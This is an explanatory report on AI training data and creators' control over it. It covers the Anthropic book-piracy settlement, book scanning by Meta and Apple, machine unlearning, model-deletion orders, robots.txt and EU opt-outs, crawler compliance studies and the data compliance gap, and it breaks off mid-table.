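Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and later took millions more books from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Three authors sued the company in August 2024.

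In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning a book that Anthropic had bought, since the scan replaced the paper copy. But he ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the ruling as finding that the legality of the books' source mattered. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than go to trial over the pirated copies.

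The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works.

The settlement doesn't pay everyone whose books Anthropic took. It covers only books from LibGen and PiLiMi, so the owner of a book that was only in Books3 gets nothing. It also excludes books that were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners of excluded books can still sue, but they would have to pay for a new lawsuit.

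Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that authors split the payment equally with their publisher if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement list, so its half could come to about $21 million. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million, which raised the expected payment per claimed work slightly, to $3,127. Three law firms filed two appeals over fees in August, and a class member then filed notice of a broader appeal, which could delay the checks.

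Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files. Some authors had asked the court for more, including deletion of Anthropic's models and a ban on training with scanned books. The judge refused because these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated that it had not used any part of LibGen or PiLiMi to train a commercially released language model, but the statement does not cover Books3. If the statement is true, destroying the LibGen and PiLiMi files takes nothing away from Anthropic's products, and those files would not have justified deleting any of its commercial models.

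The authors gave up only their claims about past copying and training, so they can still sue over Claude's outputs and Anthropic's future conduct. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal set no precedent, so other companies can still argue that their own downloads were lawful. The size of the settlement gives them an idea of what losing that argument might cost.

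### From pirated books to scanned ones

Meta seems to have responded by changing how it gets books. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a US Copyright Office case summary, Meta had earlier tried to license books from publishers but gave up because this was harder than it had expected. It then used pirate libraries.

Meta has since confirmed in court papers that it ran a program called Project Vellum to acquire and scan physical books. PayAuthors' *Meta's verified answers name the executives* (2026) describes sworn answers in which the company named the people involved in the decisions, including chief financial officer Susan Li, who approved the funding. In those answers, Meta did not give the number of books or explain how it used the scans.

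The remaining evidence comes from people suing Meta. PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026) reports that 231 authors alleged in October 2026 that the company had bought print books in bulk since about mid-2025 and used the scans to train its Muse models. Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026) describes other filings, which allege that an internal slide deck labeled pirated datasets "Unsafe" and gave the *Bartz* ruling as the reason for Vellum. The timing fits, since Alsup issued that ruling in June 2025. But the plaintiffs chose which documents to describe, and Meta is fighting to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed.

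Apple may have done the same. The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026) reports on a program called Project Borders. Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026) reports that authors in another lawsuit allege Apple found it cheaper to buy and scan books than to license ebooks.

That allegation is easy to believe. Suppose, for illustration, that buying and scanning a book costs $30. All 482,460 works in the *Bartz* settlement would then cost about $14.5 million, or 1% of what Anthropic agreed to pay. The deployer in the earlier example had to comply with a license, replace the component or breach the license. Here, the settlement made breach expensive, and companies replaced pirated copies with bought ones, which still didn't require the authors' permission.

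Authors therefore gained compensation for past piracy, but hardly any control over how their work is used. An author can't stop a company from buying their book in a shop, and earns a royalty only if the copy is new. The finished model can do the same things whether its training text came from torrented files or scanned books.

A license would give authors more say. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book to let an AI company train on their work for three years, and they could refuse. Refusing has less effect if the company can buy a print copy of the book and scan it. That option also limits what a company will pay for a license, unless the license provides something more, such as legal certainty or text that isn't in print. Authors who publish only ebooks may be in a better position, because there is no paper edition to scan and ebook sellers usually license files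 on terms that limit copying.

The law could still change in court. Alsup's approval of scanning doesn't bind other judges, and no court has ruled on Meta's program. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that Meta's training on books was fair use, but he stressed that the 13 authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and that his ruling did not make such training lawful in general. If better evidence persuaded a court that training harms the market for books, a company would need permission no matter how it obtained its copy. Authors would then have control over the training itself, which neither the Books3 takedown nor the *Bartz* settlement gave them.

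### Why deleting the data leaves the model unchanged

During training, a program shows the model a batch of examples, measures its errors and slightly adjusts its weights to reduce them. It repeats this many thousands of times. The finished model uses only the weights, so deleting all of MiniLM's training pairs would not change its results.

An engineer cannot simply delete one book from a model's weights, because training on each example changes many of the same numbers, and later examples change them again. A model may be able to reproduce a memorized passage, but usually no part of the file stores only that passage.

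The reliable remedy is to train a new model without the disputed data, which is expensive for a large model. Meta reported that its biggest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of processor time in 2024. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating the training would cost about $62 million, excluding staff and any later fine-tuning. The developer would also need to have kept records good enough to find and remove every copy of the disputed data.

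*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed when data is withdrawn. A developer divides the data into portions, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If someone withdraws a photo, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 portions, that takes roughly a twentieth of the work. But the developer has to split the data before training starts, and splitting it can make the combined system less accurate. The method would also save little work in a case like Books3, because nearly 200,000 books scattered at random would affect every portion.

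Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. These need much less computation, but they may only hide the knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that models treated with some of these methods retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten. Storing the weights with less precision, a routine way to make a model smaller, raised the figure to 83%. An author who accepted such a fix would have no easy way to check that it lasted.

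### When regulators have ordered deletion

A court or regulator can avoid the technical problem by making a company delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required this several times, mostly in privacy settlements.

| Company | Year | Complaint | What the company had to delete, besides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceptively collected Facebook users' data | Algorithms derived from the data |
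| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition | Facial-recognition models trained on their photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' consent | Algorithms built with the data |
| Ring | 2023 | Let staff view customers' private videos and trained on them without consent | Models and other products derived from the videos |
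| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Models developed from the shoppers' images |

Vincent and colleagues cite the order against Everalbum as the precedent for people who want more power over their data. The order applied to the trained product, whereas taking down Books3 couldn't affect models already trained on it. But Everalbum and the other companies under such orders had trained fairly specialized systems on their own customers' data, and none of the orders concerned a large language model. Destroying a general-purpose model that cost tens of millions of dollars is harder to justify when only a small fraction of its training data is at issue.

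The people in the data also couldn't bring these cases themselves and depended on the FTC to do so. The agency acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and not every breach of a dataset's license is one. A software developer whose code ends up in a training set would have to show that the company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, or rely on another law.

Under American copyright law, a judge who finds infringement may order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this basis. It would have to prove infringement first, and under Judge Alsup's reasoning, training on lawfully obtained text isn't infringement. Even if the newspaper proved infringement, the judge could award damages instead. And unless the law required permission to train, OpenAI could buy new copies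 of the same works, scan them and train a replacement.

To carry out a deletion order, a company would have to trace every model that used the data, including fine-tuned versions and backups. Rite Aid also had to tell the outside firms that had received its images to delete the images and anything built from them. A company can do this when it knows who has its files. Meta could delete its own copies of Llama 1 and Llama 2, but it would have no practical way to find everyone who had downloaded them.

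## How do opt-outs from AI training work, and are they obeyed?

Data is so hard to remove from a finished model that the best time to object is before anyone collects it. People who publish on the web can do so with an opt-out. This is free and doesn't require a lawyer, but its effect depends on whether data collectors read and respect it.

### What a crawler does with robots.txt

AI developers gather web text and images with crawlers, which are programs that download pages and follow the links on them. Since 1994, website owners have given crawlers instructions in a file called robots.txt. A photographer's file might look like this:

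```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A crawler that obeys this file requests it first and checks it for the crawler's own name. The first group names GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. In every address on the site, a slash follows the domain name, so "Disallow: /" covers all of them and GPTBot should not download any pages. The file doesn't name Microsoft's Bingbot, so Bingbot follows the group with the asterisk and may download everything except the drafts. The same rules apply to OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's separate crawler for search, so the photographer's pages can still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

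The photographer has to know which crawlers to name. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. The photographer's file doesn't name CCBot, so CCBot may copy the site, and OpenAI could then get the pages from the archive without sending GPTBot. Many site owners leave this gap. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined websites in five European countries and found that, of the sites that ban AI crawlers by name, between 18% (Hungary) and 53% (Poland) also ban CCBot.

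### Signals about use

The last line of the example is a Content Signal, an addition to robots.txt that the internet company Cloudflare introduced in September 2025. Ordinary robots.txt rules cover only whether a crawler may download a page, while Content Signals have separate settings for whether the page may then be used for search, for AI training or as source material for AI answers. Several other opt-out methods exist or are being developed.

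| Method | How it works | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | Bans named crawlers from some or all pages | Published internet standard |
| Content Signals | Adds a line on search, AI answers and training | Cloudflare's own extension |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | Reserves rights over text and data mining in a file, a page tag or the server's reply | Finished in 2024 by a community group of the web standards body W3C, but not an official W3C standard |
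| IETF AI Preferences | Defines a common vocabulary for different uses | Draft |
| Shared training opt-out | Addresses a robots.txt group to a purpose instead of a crawler | One engineer's draft, which four large companies plan to support |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, began work on AI preferences nearly two years ago and aimed to finish in August 2026. But that month's draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The group's chairs have proposed dropping the most disputed terms. According to an IETF meeting summary, the group doesn't intend to create any means of enforcement.

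Some opponents object to the project itself. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public pages is one of the benefits of an open web, because people need it to find, preserve and analyze information. Blunt opt-outs can harm such work. For example, a site that bans CCBot to avoid AI training also disappears from an archive that researchers use for other purposes.

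While the IETF argued, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans in late October to support a proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Under Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a website owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a purpose, such as training, where the crawler's name would normally go. The owner could then use one group to opt out of training by all four companies.

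The companies won't all treat the opt-out the same way. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding, which means looking up pages to support Gemini's answers. Microsoft will stop accepting two older page tags as an AI opt-out on March 1, 2027. A site owner who added one of those tags years ago and doesn't hear about the change will lose that opt-out.

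Signals about how a page may be used are more precise than a ban on downloading it, but compliance is harder to check. A site owner can see in the server's records if GPTBot ignores a ban. But if a crawler is allowed to download the page for search, the records look the same whether or not the company also trains on it.

### Requests, blocks and tolls

Robots.txt is only a request, so a site owner who wants to enforce it needs a network block. The server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, recognizes the crawler and refuses to send the page. This also stops crawlers that never read robots.txt, but it can fail against a crawler that pretends to be an ordinary browser and spreads its requests over many internet addresses.

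Blocking a crawler is less attractive when it collects pages for both search and AI. Googlebot gathers pages for Google's search results and for the AI-generated summaries above them, so a site owner who blocks it may lose visitors from search. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* reports that, among sites using Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Google's. Cloudflare has an interest in this finding because it sells the tool and wants Google to split its crawler, but the pattern is what we would expect if owners feared losing search traffic.

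Sites can also charge crawlers instead of blocking them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that responds to a crawler's page request with a price. A group backed mainly by American publishers has since released Really Simple Licensing, which lets a site's robots.txt point to a file of license terms and prices. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) warns that such systems could create a layer of intermediaries and make it normal to pay for access to the open web.

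### The rule in the European Union

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analyzing it automatically to find patterns or other information. Article 4(3) removes this permission if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", and gives machine-readable means as an example for online works. A company that copies works for mining despite a valid opt-out therefore needs a license. An opt-out doesn't affect the separate permission that Article 3 gives research organizations.

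Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The European Commission can fine companies that violate this duty up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so without a lawsuit, which matters for creators who can't afford one. The Act's preamble extends the duty to models trained outside the EU, though lawyers dispute whether a preamble can do that.

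Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable protocols, according to a presentation by the W3C (2025). The Commission held a consultation on which protocols to list, but had not published a list by October 2026.

All of this assumes that training an AI model counts as text and data mining. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, concluded that the text and data mining exception generally covers it. His opinion concerns a lawsuit by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google over its Gemini chatbot. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he answered them for completeness (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal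 de Justicia*, 2026). Some of his views on such matters are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

The judges have yet to rule and don't have to follow him. If they follow him, European creators will have no general right to be asked before someone trains on their work, and the opt-out will be their main protection. The exception may still have limits. In a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Munich court that found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models held that the exception covers preparing training data but not the copies that remain in the model.

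Szpunar was more willing to protect publishers from chatbots that look up articles to answer a question. He thought such a chatbot could infringe publishers' rights if it got around a paywall, or if its answer reused an article's wording so recognizably that readers no longer needed the original. This protection would apply whether or not the company had trained on their articles.

### What counts as machine-readable?

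The main dispute about the form of an opt-out is the photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, the nonprofit that made the LAION-5B dataset of image links. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from an image agency's website, used a trained model to check that the caption matched, and added the link and caption to its dataset. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, banned automated programs.

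In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It suggested in passing that an opt-out written in plain prose might count as machine-readable, since language models can understand it. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025, but held that a machine must be able to interpret an opt-out well enough to exclude the work automatically. It found that this was not possible with the agency's terms in 2021, so LAION could also rely on the general exception in Article 4.

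Open Future points out that the appeal court judged the terms by the technology of 2021, before capable language models were widely available. The same wording might be a valid opt-out today. That would help creators who can only write a sentence under their pictures, but developers would have to run a language model over the terms of every site they visit and accept its mistakes.

The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. At the hearing on September 3, 2026, the presiding judge confirmed that LAION's download was a copy in the legal sense but left open whether an exception justified it, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. He also said the court might have to refer questions to the EU's highest court. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the date for a decision.

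Courts elsewhere in Europe have reached different conclusions. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found a publisher's robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers and the defendant ran a news-monitoring service. In October 2025 a Danish court held that a ban in a web page's published policy could be enough. Neither case was about AI training. For now, a cautious owner should probably use a robots.txt rule that covers all AI crawlers, plus a statement that explicitly mentions text and data mining.

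### The United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). An opt-out can't take away a developer's fair use defense, and if that defense fails, the developer needs permission even from people who never opted out.

Publishers have tried to use the law that bans bypassing access controls. Whitford (2025) reports that a federal judge in New York rejected such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis in December 2025 because robots.txt was not a sufficient technological barrier. The judge compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026 a judge in California dismissed claims Google had brought under the same law against SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results.

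The YouTube creators whose case against ByteDance survived in October relied on YouTube's technical protections. This gives American publishers who want legal support a reason to add a real block or a login, though the SerpApi ruling suggests even that may not be enough.

### Who opts out?

Lawenda's study of November 2026, the broadest measurement of opt-outs so far, covers Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In October, Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded for each country that summer, reaching 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if it banned a known AI crawler from the whole site, carried a signal against training, used TDMRep, or clearly stated its opt-out in certain text files.

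45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs were robots.txt rules or Content Signals. TDMRep, designed specifically for the European rule, was the main method in fewer than 2% of cases.

Lawenda then compared the files with the templates of companies that host websites or provide software for them. Vendors' default settings accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a company that provides online shops. Without its template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

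| Vendor | Setting | Share of the vendor's sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Poland) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech Republic) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Shoptet (Slovakia) | On unless the owner changes it | 62.4% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

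Shoptet's new signal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, so most Czech opt-outs seem to have come from a single software update. The signal allows search, disallows training and sets no preference about AI answers.

### The sites that Common Crawl can't list

Lawenda's main lists miss most sites that ban Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and so rarely has records of those sites. To measure the effect, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official registry, which includes sites regardless of what they block.

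Of the 7,787 sites that answered, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on Common Crawl's Slovak list. The list therefore missed about a third of the opt-outs. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that ban CCBot. When Lawenda excluded opt-outs that name CCBot, the rates on and off the list were similar.

Vendor defaults account for only 30% of opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the Common Crawl list. The list's share is higher because Shoptet's signal doesn't ban CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Files written for a single site account for 47% of the sample's opt-outs, although a plugin or other tool probably generated many of them. Other countries don't publish their registries, so nobody knows how much the Czech figure of 78% would fall.

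### Whose choice is a default?

A shop owner who keeps Shoptet's setting may agree with it, not care or never have seen it. The difference between the vendors in the table suggests that most owners leave such settings alone. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", because a company chooses for its customers. Companies that set no opt-out also choose for their customers, most of whom never decided to leave their sites open to training.

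Article 4(3) requires a reservation to come from the rights holder, but the owner of a site often doesn't own the rights to everything on it. An online shop, for example, may use the manufacturer's photographs. The Hamburg appeal court accepted an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency had a contract with him. A software company that preselects a setting for thousands of shops has a weaker claim to be reserving rights on behalf of the photographers whose pictures those shops use. If courts reject defaults, most of the Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list could have no legal effect.

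There is still a good argument for defaults. *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that nearly all wanted a way to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60% were unfamiliar with robots.txt. Only 17% of those using Squarespace had turned on its opt-out. If people with a strong interest in refusing rarely find the setting, leaving it off doesn't show what they want. Asking each customer when they set up a site, as Cloudflare has done since July 2025, would give better evidence of their wishes than any default.

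### A share of sites is not a share of text

In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as others in the same country. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation.

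*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind three widely used collections of training text. It found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains.

The share of sites that opt out can differ greatly from the share of pages, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 publishers have 10,000 pages each and 980 small businesses have 20 pages each. If five publishers opt out, that is 0.5% of the sites but 23% of the pages. If 40 small businesses opt out because of a default, that is 4% of the sites but less than 0.4% of the pages. So Shoptet's update, which more than quadrupled the Czech opt-out rate, probably removed a much smaller share of Czech text than of Czech sites.

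Counting the text directly gives figures in between. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to another large collection, which removed 8% of it. Both figures are shares of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

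### Do the crawlers obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and monitored the server logs for 40 days, during which 130 bots identified themselves. They first asked bots to slow down, then to keep to part of the site, and then to stay out completely. A bot that obeys a complete ban requests only robots.txt, so they measured compliance with the ban by the share of a bot's requests that were for that file.

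Bots complied most often with requests in robots.txt to slow down and least often with requests to stay out. Crawlers that analyze search rankings complied most, followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot made notable efforts to comply. But some bots seemed to comply although they rarely checked robots.txt, which suggests that some of the measured compliance was coincidental. For example, a bot that loads one page an hour satisfies a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, whether or not it has read the request.

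Liu and colleagues used their own websites to test whether AI crawlers obey opt-outs. Most crawlers from large companies did, but ByteDance's Bytespider, one of the first crawlers that large publishers tried to ban, did not.

To catch disguised crawlers, Cloudflare bought new domains in August 2025, banned all bots from them and asked the AI search engine Perplexity what they contained. Perplexity answered in detail. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, others disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser took over. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same ban. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. The test concerned pages fetched to answer questions, so it doesn't show that Perplexity trained a model on them.

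TollBit, which sells publishers a system for charging AI companies, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that went against robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, and its figures also include assistants that fetch pages for users.

These results suggest that well-known companies' training crawlers usually obey opt-outs, while assistants and less prominent bots are less reliable. A crawler that hides its name doesn't appear in these studies under its operator's name, which can make the operator look better than it is, while an impostor calling itself GPTBot makes OpenAI look worse than it is. None of the tests can show whether a company whose crawler obeys opt-outs also buys text from a supplier whose crawler ignores them.

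### Opting out of The Stack

Programmers who share code on GitHub can't edit GitHub's robots.txt, so BigCode built its own opt-out for The Stack, the collection of openly licensed code on which it trained StarCoder. Programmers can enter their GitHub username on a search page called "Am I in The Stack?" to see which of their projects are in the dataset. To have projects removed, they submit a request through GitHub, which proves that they control the account.

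BigCode set a deadline of November 20, 2023 for requests to opt out of version 2 of the dataset. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) reports that BigCode removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organizations, about one in 67,000 of the roughly 104 million projects collected.

The small number of opt-outs doesn't prove that nearly everyone approved, because programmers had to hear about The Stack, look themselves up and act before the deadline. Many of those 104 million projects probably belong to people who no longer follow them. Others may not have minded, since they had already published their code under licenses that allow nearly any use. Still, people need to know they are in a dataset before they can opt out, and BigCode went further than most AI developers by letting them search the data.

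An opt-out request takes effect only from the dataset's next version. Requests that missed the deadline for that version had to wait for the following one, and by then BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the code. The dataset's terms require users to switch to the newest version, but BigCode can't check whether everyone who downloaded an old one has done so. Copies of the code in other people's projects can also stay in the dataset, because a request covers only the account that made it.

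### What an opt-out can't reach

Web opt-outs also don't remove pages that were already collected. Common Crawl checks robots.txt when it visits a page, so its archive still holds pages from sites that later banned its crawler. Fan and colleagues had to apply the newer rules themselves to remove those pages. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, did the same for their training data, but a developer who downloads the archive doesn't have to remove them.

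A site's robots.txt also doesn't apply to copies of its text on other sites. After Fan and colleagues removed every site that had opted out, they searched the remaining text for 50-token passages that matched pages from nytimes.com. The share of documents with such a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, or by about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches they inspected were republished articles, which would have been removed only if the sites republishing them had also opted out. The photographer in the example has the same difficulty if a magazine, a fan page and a customer's shop all display the same picture.

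Even a perfect opt-out gives a photographer no say in how people use the model. If the developer obeys and trains on other people's photographs instead, the police can still use the model to recognize faces.

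## Does withholding data weaken AI models?

A photographer who only wants her pictures kept out of AI training has what she wants once a company obeys her opt-out. If she wants to bargain with the company, its models must also get noticeably worse without her pictures, or a rival's models must get better with them.

### Three ways to use data as leverage

Vincent and colleagues describe three ways people can use data to put pressure on a company. People can withhold or delete their data in a data strike. They can contribute data meant to make the company's system work badly, which researchers call data poisoning. Or they can give their data to a competitor. The framework predates ChatGPT, and many of its examples are search engines and recommendation systems, which learn from their users' clicks and ratings.

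| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Many participants, or a few with unusual data | A company with plenty of data barely notices a small strike |
| Degrading | Effort, and often technical skill or close coordination | It is deceptive and possibly illegal, and the company may detect and delete the bad data |
| Giving to a competitor | A competitor able to use the data, and often a legal right to transfer it | The competitor may still lack money or customers |

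Each method can also harm people other than the company. Strikers usually suffer most from their own strike. For example, someone who hides their film ratings gets worse recommendations, and if speakers of a small language withheld everything they had written in it, chatbots would probably write that language badly. Degrading data does more damage to bystanders. Vincent and colleagues warn that vandalizing Wikipedia to hurt large companies would also harm its readers and every small organization that relies on it. If the company finds and deletes the bad data, the effect is the same as a strike, but the participants have put in more effort and taken more legal risk.

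Giving data to a competitor can work with far fewer people than withholding it. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that data from 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data. A model improves most from the first data it gets, so a small competitor gains a lot from a group whose departure would barely affect a large company.

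### How quickly do models get worse?

A language model's error tends to fall as its training data grows, but each further improvement takes much more data than the last. As an illustration, suppose that the part of the error that more data could remove is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data. If creators withhold a share f of the data, this part of the error is multiplied by (1 − f)^(−0.1).

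| Share of data withheld | Rise in reducible error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 58% |

The exponent is an assumption, and the true value depends on the model, the data and how researchers measure error. With an exponent of −0.3, losing half the data would raise the error by 23%. The calculation also assumes that the missing data resembles the rest and that the developer finds no replacement.

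These averages understate the power of a group that holds most of the data on one subject. Suppose 0.1% of a model's training text is about a rare disease, and the journals and hospitals that publish 90% of that text withdraw it. The model loses 0.09% of its data, and its overall error rises by less than 0.01%. But if its error on questions about the disease depends only on text about the disease, that error rises by 26%. The real increase would be smaller, because the model also learns from general medical text. Still, a company that sells a medical assistant would have a reason to negotiate with these publishers, while a company that sells a coding assistant would not.

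*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of how many facts a model has learned, gives some idea of how often obscure knowledge comes from sites that have opted out. It dropped every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that use robots.txt to restrict Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which removed 809 of 2,664 questions (30.4%). The paper explains that the answers to such niche questions might appear on very few websites. It did not check whether each answer was available elsewhere, so a model trained without these sites might still answer some of the 809 questions.

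### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues measured how obeying opt-outs affects a model's performance. They call this effect the data compliance gap, defined as the difference in performance between two models that are identical except that one was trained without the sites that had opted out. Their models had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that had lost 8% of its text to opt-outs.

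In the first experiment, researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%. The compliant model led only because of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the other model scored 52.2% and guessing would score about 50%. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on everything would lead by 0.3 points. Either difference is too small to give anyone bargaining power.

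The compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool it. Fan and colleagues suggest that science, medical and news sites, which often opt out, are good sources for learning to handle both.

The researchers then removed text from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had opted out. This cut the remaining text by about 4%, but the scores hardly changed, even on questions about politics and recent changes to Wikipedia, probably because other websites repeat what newspapers report. A news publisher that withholds its archive from training therefore has little leverage, even if every other publisher on the list does the same.

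In the second experiment, on specialist fields, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the opted-out pages from one field. Adding medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science claims. Adding news sites or math and science sites made no clear difference.

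The medical gain is the best evidence that specialist publishers have some leverage, but it is modest. Adding math and science pages changed the score on health and science claims by 1.1 points, which Fan and colleagues treat as noise, so chance may explain part of the medical gain too. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the news sites, so they were more likely to show an effect.

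The small size of the models is a more serious limit. On four-option questions based on *New York Times* articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. Models that retain so little of their training data can't show how much a large model would lose from compliance. Larger models memorize more, so the gap may well grow with size, but Fan and colleagues leave that question open.

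Their comparison also leaves out the effect of earlier opt-outs. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, so both models lacked pages from sites that had already banned its crawler. The experiment measured only the additional effect of obeying later bans.

Fan and colleagues conclude that developers should respect robots.txt because they lose little by doing so. A developer who loses so little has no strong excuse to refuse, but also has little reason to offer creators anything in return for their data.

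### Apertus

A much larger project applied the same idea to models people can use. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center, one with 8 billion weights and the other with 70 billion. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

The team selected the million websites that supplied the most text in English and the million that supplied the most in other languages. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file banned AI crawlers, they removed all the site's text collected between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. They kept sites whose file they could not retrieve, so they will have missed some bans.

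The table compares the models' average scores, before any training as chatbots, with those of similar-sized models whose weights are public.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
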